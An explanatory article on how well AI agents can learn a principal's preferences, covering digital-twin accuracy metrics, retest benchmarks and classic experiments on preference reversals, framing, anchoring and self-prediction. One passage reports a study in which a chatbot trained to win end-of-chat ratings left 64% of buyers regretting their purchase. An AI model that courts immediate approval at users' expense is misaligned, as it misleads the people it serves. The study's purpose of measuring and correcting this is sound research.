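# How accurately AI agents can learn a user's preferences from interviews and interaction

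## What it means for an agent to know what someone wants

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf and works out its own steps. Most agents now run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The person an agent acts for is its principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an essay on what such agents may do to markets, argue that a principal needs an agent to be capable, to know the principal's preferences and to act on them faithfully. These can fail separately. An agent that is entirely loyal and able to complete any purchase may still buy the wrong thing because it is mistaken about what the principal wants. How accurately agents can learn a user's preferences depends a good deal on what "accurately" means.

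### A flight to New York

*AcCoRD* (2026), a test of agents in shopping and travel planning, opens with a user asking an agent to book a flight to New York and lists what may be missing from the request. The traveller may have forgotten to give dates. They may be strict about price but flexible about layovers. Their budget may rule out every available flight, so that the agent has to negotiate a compromise. And they may only realise that they want a checked bag once the agent shows them a fare that includes one. Direct questions would not have revealed this last preference, because the traveller did not have it before seeing the fare.

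A booking still has to be exact. "It can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close," as Andrew Jordan of the travel-software company Travelport told Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*. Human travel agents close part of the distance by reading between the lines. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) found that they infer unstated needs from indirect signals, and that travellers do not see AI systems doing the same. Consumers are handing over such tasks anyway. CBS News (2026), in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, reported that many already use agents for product research and purchases. (United's objections concerned security and federal rules, not misread wishes.)

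Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what someone wants: asking questions, collecting ratings or watching what they pick. Shahidi and colleagues note that the principal may be unable to put everything into words, and that the agent may misread the words it has. They describe an online worker who wrote about liking games and puzzles and never taking tasks that last over half an hour, pay under $10 an hour or require an audio recording. A language model can rank new tasks from that description, and it might reasonably infer that the worker would dislike recording video too. But that inference rests on what people who write such things usually want, and only the worker can confirm it. Shahidi and colleagues expect better models to misread less, but an agent may still be unable to learn what the principal cannot articulate.

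The worker wrote down a stated preference, which is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply they want. The two conflict when a traveller says that price matters most and then pays extra for a direct flight. The wish for a checked bag is a constructed preference, because the traveller formed it while choosing rather than recalling it from memory. If many preferences are like this, an agent cannot simply collect them, so *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences as well as elicit them.

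### Putting a person into a model

A language model starts with no information about a particular principal. Developers usually supply it in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. They include an interview transcript, a list of survey answers or a summary, and an instruction to answer as this person would. This does not change the model itself, so without that text its answers are no longer tailored to the person.

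The format of the information about a person can affect how accurately a model predicts their answers. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey, using language models to answer as each person. They put each person's past answers into the prompt either as a narrative summary or as the original questions and answers. When the prompt included all the available data, the original format gave higher accuracy for all three models. The largest gain was from 65.7% to 75.5%.

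The alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal numerical weights by training it further on examples. These usually come from many people, and the model learns from them how a given background tends to go with a given answer. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried both approaches with interviews and survey responses from 1,052 US adults. They scored the models on questions whose answers the models had not seen from the person being predicted. Without fine-tuning, one open-weight model matched people's answers 69.0% of the time when its prompt contained their interview and survey text. After fine-tuning on other participants' material, including their answers to the test questions, it reached 75.2%. Fine-tuning on demographic facts alone produced only 62.2%, so the training did little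 without detailed information about the individual. A personal assistant facing a one-off decision often has no answers from other people to train on, whereas a survey firm can collect them.

### Which truth to score against

An accuracy figure like 75.2% requires a ground truth, the record against which researchers check predictions. For preferences, there are at least four candidates: what the person says now, what they say later, what they choose, and what they are glad of afterwards. Because these don't always agree, it matters which one a researcher uses.

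What people say they want often differs from what they choose. On social media, for example, people click on things that they say they do not want in their feeds. Those clicks are choices among options that someone else arranged, so they are not necessarily a better guide to what people want than what they say. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought that platforms keep ranking by engagement because it suits the platforms' incentives, not because it reflects users' values.

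People can also end up dissatisfied with what they chose. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) considers whether a recommender should aim at what users choose or at what makes them better off, and treats regret as the loss a person feels when the chosen option turns out worse than one they passed up. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that the gap between choice and later satisfaction can be wide. They recruited 200 people for a simulated shop and gave each a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants asked a chatbot about products whose features were not displayed, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating.

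Some participants used a chatbot that the team had trained to earn good ratings at the end of the conversation. They rated it 3.74 on average at first and 2.65 once they knew the outcome, and the regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to keep or return the item, was 64%. The others used a chatbot trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Their average ratings were 3.69 at first and 3.71 once they knew the outcome, with a regret rate of 23%. The initial ratings were therefore nearly the same, even though the two chatbots had served people very differently. The participants were shopping to an assigned requirement, so their tastes had no reason to change between the two ratings, but by the second they knew more about what they had bought.

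People can also misjudge what helps them. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) compared students' ratings of vocabulary memory aids with how many attempts they needed to get each flashcard right. The higher-rated aid also worked faster in only 51% of 73 pairs. When students compared two aids side by side, their choice matched the learning results in 41% of 59 pairs. These samples are small, but an agent that perfectly predicted the students' opinions would have been a poor guide to which aids helped them learn.

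The right ground truth depends on the purpose. A pollster wants the answer that people would give today, while someone who lets an agent buy a sofa wants to still like it in a year. Most large studies of AI agents score the agents against what people say, largely because that is the easiest of the four ground truths to collect.

### Accuracy and correlation

For answers on a numerical scale, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between guess and answer, measured as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the agent guesses 6, the guess is off by one step out of six and scores 0.833. When the options have no order, as with a favourite airline, accuracy is the share of exact matches.

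This measure can give a high score to an agent that knows nothing about anyone. Suppose four people rate their liking for window seats from 0 to 100, and their answers are 40, 50, 60 and 70. An agent that guesses 55 for everyone is off by 15, 5, 5 and 15, an average of 10, so it scores 90% accuracy without distinguishing between any of them. Another agent that guesses 20, 30, 40 and 50 is off by 20 for each person and scores only 80%, although it ranks the four correctly and gets the differences between them right.

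Correlation measures whether higher guesses go with higher answers, which accuracy misses here. It runs from −1 to 1. The agent with the low but well-ordered guesses has a correlation of 1. Correlation is undefined for the agent that always guesses 55, because its guesses do not vary, and Kinzinger and Hartmann count such cases as 0. Which measure matters more depends on the job. An agent that bids at an auction needs guesses at the right level, while an airline deciding which customers to offer a window seat first needs them in the right order.

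Accuracy and correlation behaved very differently in their German data. When they removed all information about the person, one model still scored 65 to 66% accuracy, with a correlation of zero. Giving the models the full set of past answers instead of only basic demographics raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average across their set-ups. Correlation rose by about 0.22, from roughly 0.3. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the score of a simple baseline that guesses the same answer for everyone. The natural baseline is the item mean (the average of everyone's answers to the question) for numerical answers, and the most common answer for multiple-choice questions.

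Correlation has a trap of its own, since one can compute it in two directions. Imagine that three travellers rate direct flights, aisle seats and 5 a.m. departures:

| | Direct flight | Aisle seat | 5 a.m. departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Ben | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Chloe | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Agent's guess for each of them | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The agent has guessed the item mean every time. Each column compares people on one question, and the guesses within it are identical, so they don't show who likes an item more. Each row compares questions for one person, and there the correlation between guesses and answers is above 0.98 for all three travellers. It is that high because the travellers share broad preferences, such as liking direct flights and hating to get up at four. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) calls the column version item-level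 correlation and the row version profile correlation. In its tests of digital twins, profile correlations were consistently higher. On one set of 17 tasks, most item-level correlations were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were within the range that random answers would produce.

A high profile correlation has some value, because an agent choosing among flights for Ana needs to know that she would take the direct one over the dawn departure. But a stranger could have predicted that, so the correlation is not evidence that the agent has learned anything about Ana.

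### Measuring against people's own consistency

People do not always answer the same question the same way. Park and colleagues put the same questions to their participants twice, two weeks apart. Retest agreement, the share of answers that matched, was 79.5% on items from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. Some mismatches come from slips and clumsy questions, others from people being unsure of their answers or changing their minds. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect an agent to match a person's answers every time.

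Many researchers therefore divide the agent's accuracy by the retest agreement. Take round numbers: people match themselves 80% of the time, the agent matches them 72% of the time, and the commonest answer is right 60% of the time. The ratio is 72/80, or 90%, which sounds close to perfect. But the commonest answer, which takes no account of the individual at all, gets 60/80, or 75%. A stricter measure starts from the simple guess:

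share of gap closed = (agent − simple guess) / (retest agreement − simple guess)

Here that is 12/20, so the agent has closed 60% of the gap. Economists use a closely related measure. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues asked how much of the predictable variation in people's behaviour a theory captures, for instance in how they value lotteries. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) defines the measure as the reduction in error that a model achieves over a naive baseline, divided by the largest reduction possible.

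The share of the gap that an agent closes between a baseline and retest agreement depends heavily on the baseline. In Park and colleagues' study, always guessing the most common answer scored 59.3%, and the best agent without fine-tuning scored 72.8%. The agent therefore reached 92% of retest agreement and closed 67% of the gap. If the baseline were random guessing, at 35%, the same agent would have closed 85% of the gap. Guessing the most common answer also requires some information, since one has to survey people to find out what it is.

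Retest agreement is a sensible benchmark for an agent's accuracy, but it is not a strict upper limit. Suppose a traveller answers "aisle" 80% of the time and "window" 20% of the time, independently each day. Two of the traveller's answers will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), but an agent that always guesses "aisle" will be right 80% of the time. The agent's rate is higher because only the traveller's answer varies when the two are compared, whereas both answers vary in a retest.

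The same holds for correlations. Each answer can be treated as a lasting view plus some noise from the day. The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. If views stay fixed and the noise on the two days is unrelated, the retest correlation equals the reliability. A retest has noise in both sets of answers, but an agent that knew everyone's lasting view exactly would face noise only in the answers it has to predict. Its correlation could therefore reach the square root of the reliability, so a retest correlation of 0.64 gives a cap of 0.80. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses this result from classical measurement theory to set a ceiling for predictions of how safe streets look to people. The cap is theoretical, and *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral"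 Physical Descriptions* (2026) points out that measured scores can sometimes exceed it through sampling noise.

The benchmark also depends on how long people wait before answering again. On 108 of the 131 survey items that Park and colleagues could compare, participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than the reliability that earlier researchers had estimated from interviews two years apart. People who remember their previous answers and repeat them will also look more consistent. An agent that matches the retest figure may still make quite different mistakes. A person's two answers probably differ most on matters they hardly care about, whereas an agent with the same overall score could be wrong about something that person would never give up.

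## Experiments in which the question changes the preference

People mostly give the same answer when a researcher repeats a question, but their answers are much less consistent when the researcher asks about the same options in a different way. An agent that interviews a user may therefore reach different conclusions about the user's preferences depending on how it asks.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

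In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected value, or average gain per play over many plays, was $3.95 for the safer bet and $3.94 for the riskier one.

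The 173 students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Anyone who would rather play the safer bet should ask a higher price for it. The students picked the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the riskier one. When they picked the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time.

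Carelessness does not explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated what answers random mistakes would produce if a student's true ranking of each pair of bets were the same in both tasks, and no rate of mistakes fitted the actual answers. The students also rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed them as when they did not.

They proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer one's, the more people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes had almost no correlation with which bet people chose (−0.03). Possible losses influenced choices but not prices. People in this experiment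 stated what they would pay for a bet, not what they would sell it for, and reversals were less common. One participant in a later experiment said that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at "relative point value" when bidding. His account fits the correlations, although people are often wrong about why they chose something.

That later experiment was designed to make 14 students take the task as seriously as possible. They played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money, answered everything three times and heard their earlier answers before the last round. The payment rule also rewarded honest prices, because a student's price decided only whether they sold the bet, not how much they received for it. If a randomly drawn counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the student received the counteroffer, and otherwise the student played the bet. Six students still reversed every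 time they had chosen the safer bet, and five more did so sometimes.

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports a repeat of the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and players staked their own money. Forty-four people, seven of them dealers, completed the experiment. Players chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the riskier one higher.

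The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, which players could pay the dealer to take away. These bets help test a more mundane explanation, that people ask high prices because they enjoy gambling and want to keep the bet. With a bad bet, wanting to keep it would lower the amount players offered to escape it, which would work against the predicted reversal. In 76% of the cases where players chose the riskier bad bet, they then offered more to escape it than to escape the safer one. This result is a little less secure than the first, since Lichtenstein and Slovic left out about a third of the pairs of bad bets, mostly because players had priced one bet as good and the other as bad.

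Economists had reason to hope that preference reversals would disappear, because their theory of choice assumes that one set of preferences underlies both prices and choices. David Grether and Charles Plott's *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." The reversals persisted when people received real payments, so they did not occur only because nothing was at stake. Grether and Plott found more reversals with payments than without, although economists have since questioned whether their measure supports that comparison. Collins and James (2015) describe the phenomenon as robust to the variations in method that Grether and Plott introduced.

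### The same deaths in two descriptions

Framing experiments change only how the options are described, whereas the betting experiments changed what people had to do with them. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of them, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although its outcome was the same under both descriptions.

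Each student saw only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of them would have answered differently had they seen the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life or dollar counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 lives therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people tend to prefer the certain programme. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people tend to prefer the gamble.

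The way choices are presented can lead people to pick a combination they would reject if they saw it as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those picks amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite picks, which only 3% made, amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When 86 other people saw the two combined packages side by side, all of them chose the better one. An agent that asked its user about each decision separately and carried out every answer could end up with the worse package.

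Ambiguous wording might explain part of the disease result, since "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200. The psychologist David Mandel added the word "exactly" and found a smaller gap, 59% against 43%. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, repeated the test with about 98 people per group, compared with about 38 in Mandel's, and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly".

The effect has replicated well in larger samples, though it was smaller. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the disease problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples. The standardised effect was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study. It was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86% of the samples and in the opposite direction in none. FORRT's database of replications lists four successful ones for *The Framing of Decisions and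 the Psychology of Choice*. In one, which tested another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 49% of people would travel to a different branch of a shop for a discount on a cheap item, but only 32% would do so for a discount on an expensive one.

### Prices that follow an irrelevant number

Questions about price often come with a number attached, and that number, called an anchor, can pull the answer towards itself. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products worth about $70 on average. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase. These are some of the average amounts, with the students sorted by their two digits:

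| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

The price of each product roughly triples from the lowest fifth to the highest. Within each row, though, the keyboard is priced above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one, and more than 95% of the students agreed with those orderings. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone who might pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for the average wine could say yes to $25 for no particular reason. To stay consistent, they then have to value the rare wine at more than $25. Their later answers will look orderly even though they depend on an arbitrary first answer.

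Considering a suggested payment first can change how much people ask for, even when they know what they are pricing. Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second tone, then asked for the lowest payment they would accept to hear more of it. People who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40.

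Anchoring on prices has not held up as well as framing. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to generate a price between €0 and €9.90. Participants said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named their lowest selling price. People with the highest fifth of rolls asked only 7% more than people with the lowest fifth, a difference that could be due to chance. In the original experiment, the highest fifth offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as the lowest, depending on the product. Unlike the original participants, those in Amsterdam were selling rather than buying, and they rolled the die themselves, which made it obvious that the number was meaningless.

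Reviews of the literature suggest that such details matter. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe earlier results on preferences as inconsistent. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of anchored prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than early experiments had reported. The effect was weaker when people were selling and stronger when the anchor was not random. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 effect sizes from judgments of every kind, finds a large effect overall but a reduced or absent one when the anchor is a random number. It also links financial incentives to weaker anchoring, whereas Li and colleagues found no discernible difference. The finding that anchors move guesses about facts seems secure. When Klein and colleagues asked people to estimate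 quantities such as the height of Mount Everest, the effect appeared in all 36 samples.

A shopping agent is much less likely to mention a random number, such as someone's social security number, than a list price or a typical budget, and non-random anchors have stronger effects. But list prices and budgets also carry information, so a person who offers more after hearing what sofas usually cost may be responding to that information. An agent also cannot easily correct for each principal's suggestibility. Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and concluded that existing measures do not reliably capture how susceptible a given person is.

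### Constructed or discovered

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, James Bettman and other psychologists drew a general theory from results like these. They argued that people often construct a preference on the spot from some basic values and whatever the question makes prominent, as the traveller did with the checked bag.

People may have a steady view of the odds and of the money, with the question changing only how they combine them. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people judge gambles in different ways. Under some conditions, ratings of attractiveness fitted a model that adds a person's sense of the odds to the value they put on the prize, while prices fitted a model that multiplies the two. The same underlying scales worked for both.

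People also construct preferences when the question isn't about money. Ariely and colleagues describe an earlier experiment about two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, presumably because a number of jobs is hard to evaluate on its own. People who compared them directly favoured the second.

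Plott came to a different view, the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out which choices satisfy them. If so, first answers in a laboratory are beginners' mistakes, and economists should look at what people do once they have learned the task. Some evidence fits this hypothesis. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested the effects of repetition, feedback and incentives in markets, and Collins and James credit these conditions with making reversals less frequent. In another experiment with repeated auctions, sellers' opening prices produced the usual reversals, but the amounts of money involved had fallen significantly by the final prices.

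It is less clear that people in these markets discover their own preferences. After the participants in Amsterdam had traded their wine, the prices they named moved closer together within each trading group, and other traders' behaviour had more influence in groups of eight than in pairs. The participants may have taken other people's prices as a guide rather than learned what the wine was worth to them, since people with different tastes have no reason to converge as they get to know those tastes better. Growing consistency in one person's choices is also ambiguous because, as Ariely and colleagues point out, someone who remembers an arbitrary first choice and sticks to it will look just like someone with a real preference. In their experiments with the unpleasant tone, neither repeated experience nor an auction removed the effect of the anchor.

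The discovery account seems most plausible for choices that people make often and whose results they soon notice, such as which seat to take on a weekly flight. Construction explains more when the choice is rare or the options are unfamiliar, as with a first house, and when people must express a preference in an awkward form, such as a selling price for a gamble. Much ordinary shopping falls in between. The business students knew which wine they preferred, and an agent could have learned this from them reliably, but they had a much weaker idea of what either bottle was worth to them.

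### Two interviews with the same man

An agent could infer opposite preferences from the same person depending on whether it asked him to choose between options or to price them. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student about two bets played for points. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost him 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 and otherwise lost him 100. The expected values were nearly equal, at 385 points for A and 386 for B. He chose B over A all three times he was asked. But when he set selling prices, he asked for 500, 650 and 550 points for A and 400 each time for B, the most he could win on it.

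Suppose that one agent had interviewed him by asking for prices and another by asking for choices. The first would have averages of 567 for A and 400 for B, and would conclude that he prefers A. The second would have three choices out of three in favour of B. More questions would not bring them together. A simple way to write each price is

stated price = underlying value + effect of being asked for a price + noise

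If the noise is independent from one question to the next, averaging *n* prices shrinks it by a factor of √*n*. The middle term stays the same size however many prices the agent collects, and the agent cannot separate it from the underlying value using prices alone. The first agent would therefore become more and more certain of A, and the second of B.

The usual tests would not expose the problem. If each agent had to predict his answer to a new question of the kind it had been asking, both would probably get the ranking right, because his ranking within each format did not change on retest. Only a test that trained an agent on prices and scored it on choices, or the reverse, would reveal the problem.

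An agent that asked both kinds of question would at least notice the conflict, and could then rely on the answers closest to its task. It could use his choices to pick a bet for him to play, and his prices to sell one of his bets. If he would also buy at the prices he named, an agent that acted on both kinds of answer could pay 550 of his points for A, swap it for B because he prefers B, and sell B for 400. He would have the same bets as before and 150 fewer points, and the agent could repeat the cycle.

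Lichtenstein and Slovic pointed out this kind of conflict to the 11 students who had reversed in the roulette experiment, and explained the losing cycle to those who still would not change their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the cycle. Because the interviewer pressed harder the longer students resisted, some of the new answers may have come more from pressure than from reflection. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt about the bets, so an agent would have had no single ranking to learn from them.

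## Experiments on how well people predict and explain their own choices

Agents are more likely to ask people what they will use, whether they will like it, and why than to ask them to price a gamble. Most people can answer the first kind of question without hesitation. For about fifty years, psychologists have compared such answers with what the same people, or others like them, later did and felt.

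### Predicted and actual generosity

People tend to think that they are more generous than their peers. In *Feeling "holier than thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked whether this is because people are too cynical about their peers or too charitable about themselves. Before a flower sale for the American Cancer Society, they asked students whether they would buy a daffodil. Dunning reports in *The paradox of knowing* (2013) that 83% of the students predicted they would buy one. The students expected 56% of their peers to buy one, and 43% did. In a laboratory game where each player could cooperate with a partner or betray them, 84% of participants predicted that they would cooperate. Participants expected 64% of the others to cooperate, and 61% did.

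The students therefore knew fairly accurately how students behave, but thought they were exceptions. Dunning explains that people consider circumstances when they predict what others will do, but mostly consider their own intentions when they predict what they will do themselves. In another experiment, a research assistant spilled jigsaw pieces in front of either one person or a group of three. Students who only read about the situation said they would be about 90% likely to help in either case, but expected being in a group to cut other people's rate of helping from 72% to 50%. When the researchers ran the experiment, the rate fell from 50% to 23%. The students had overestimated how often both they and others would help, but had predicted the effect of the group quite well for everyone except themselves.

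Self-predictions can be much too high overall and still help show who is more likely to do something. Before a US presidential election, 90% of the eligible students in a large psychology class said they would vote, and 61% did. An agent that believed them all would have been right at most 71% of the time, even if every voter had predicted voting and everyone who expected to abstain did so. Guessing that everybody would vote would have been right 61% of the time. In one of Dunning's voting studies, students' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.51 with what they did, but predictions by other students who knew just five things about a person's view of the election did almost as well, at 0.48.

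People don't always overestimate themselves by the same amount, so an agent can't correct for this just by lowering its estimate. Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad ran experiments on cheating with 1,839 people in Canada and 1,381 in the United States, which Urban (2024) summarises in *Published in JESP*. On a maths task, people who predicted their own behaviour expected far more cheating than occurred among people who had the opportunity to cheat. The researchers did not find this gap with a different test of dishonesty. The errors most relevant to a shopping agent may have little to do with morality, such as the underestimates of future spending and of how long tasks will take that are listed in *On the psychology of self-prediction*.

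### How far intentions carry into behaviour

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it, but this could be because the intention and the behaviour both come from an old habit. To test whether strengthening intentions changes behaviour, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the treated group would have a stronger intention than one from the control group 68% of the time, but would do more of the behaviour only 60% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

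Some of the change in behaviour probably didn't come from the change in intentions. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, note that Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments whose treatments barely affected intentions, and behaviour still rose by 0.20 standard deviations. But treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, so intentions do seem to matter.

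An interviewer usually wants to know how well an existing intention predicts behaviour, not what would happen if the intention changed. Conner and Norman found an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and behaviour across 465 studies, so differences in intention account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Among studies that also took past behaviour into account, the figure was 0.22. Past behaviour therefore provides much of the same information about future behaviour as intentions do. An agent with a year of someone's grocery orders may learn little more by asking whether they intend to keep buying vegetables.

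Intentions predict behaviour much better when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 for people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 for people with less stable ones. Intentions also predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult or, in most studies that tested this, when it conflicts with another goal. An agent could ask about an intention twice, a few weeks apart, and give it less weight if it has changed.

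Asking about enjoyment also helps. People's ratings of how pleasant or interesting an activity is correlate with whether they do it at 0.30, compared with 0.19 for ratings of how healthy or valuable it is. Before buying someone a treadmill, an agent would do better to ask whether they enjoy running than whether they think running is good for them.

### Posters that people chose after giving reasons

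People can also be disappointed after doing exactly what they intended. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures, such as a cat perched on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women first wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their choice of university and degree. Everyone then rated the posters, and the experimenter left each woman alone to pick one to take home.

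Of the 21 women who had not written about the posters, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. About 25 days later, a caller who did not know which group each woman had been in asked whether she still had the poster, whether she had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it and what she would sell it for. On a scale that combined these answers and had an average of zero, the women who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26.

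Wilson and colleagues think that the women wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), although hardly anyone in the other group wanted one. For the art posters the numbers were closer (1.59 and 1.20). It may be easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is appealing about a Monet. The women then adopted the opinion that their reasons implied. Once they had the poster at home, they presumably stopped analysing it, and their usual taste returned.

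An interviewer would have had no warning of this. Just before choosing a poster, the women who had given reasons rated it slightly higher than the other women rated theirs. The opinions implied by their written reasons also had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ratings they gave next. Checking their reasons against their ratings would therefore have made the interview look more trustworthy, even though the reasons had probably shifted the ratings.

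If giving reasons does harm only by leading people to the wrong poster, women who gave reasons but still chose an art poster should have been as happy with it as women who chose one without giving reasons. They scored −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the women who gave no reasons. The experiment was small, so the difference between these groups of 14 and 19 could be due to chance, but analysing a picture might also make people enjoy it less, whichever one they choose.

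Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991) had already found that students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about strawberry jam. That result is harder to interpret because a student may like a jam that experts dislike. The later phone call avoided this problem by comparing the women's choices with their own later satisfaction.

### Predictions about feelings

Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who also led the poster experiment, helped establish research on how well people predict their own emotions. In their review, *Affective Forecasting*, they point out that people usually know whether an experience will be pleasant. Most people, for example, come home from a music shop with something they like. The research became well known for showing that people misjudge how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. College football fans expected a win or a loss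 to affect their happiness more than it did, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about the game afterwards.

In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected that the usual method exaggerates people's errors in predicting their feelings. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general. After the event, they ask people how happy they are, without mentioning the event. People may think the first question is about how they will feel about the event, in which case the two answers measure different things.

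Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked students to imagine that Barack Obama had won and to predict their happiness on a scale from 1 to 9. They analysed the answers of 394 students who preferred either Obama or John McCain. Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 and McCain's about 3. In the days after Obama won, half of the students rated how happy they were in general, and the other half rated how happy they were about the result. In the first half, supporters of both candidates had predicted more extreme feelings than they reported. In the second, McCain's supporters had predicted their happiness accurately, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual happiness was 0.30 for happiness in general and 0.89 for happiness about the result.

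A second study supports their explanation. Of 99 students who were asked to predict how happy they would be "in general" after an election, at least 75% said they had thought the question was about the election result.

The 0.89 is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because the two camps' predictions were about four and a half points apart, and a stranger who knew only which candidate a student supported could have predicted much of the difference. Levine and colleagues also accept that people overestimate how much a single event will affect their general mood, even if the usual method makes the error look larger.

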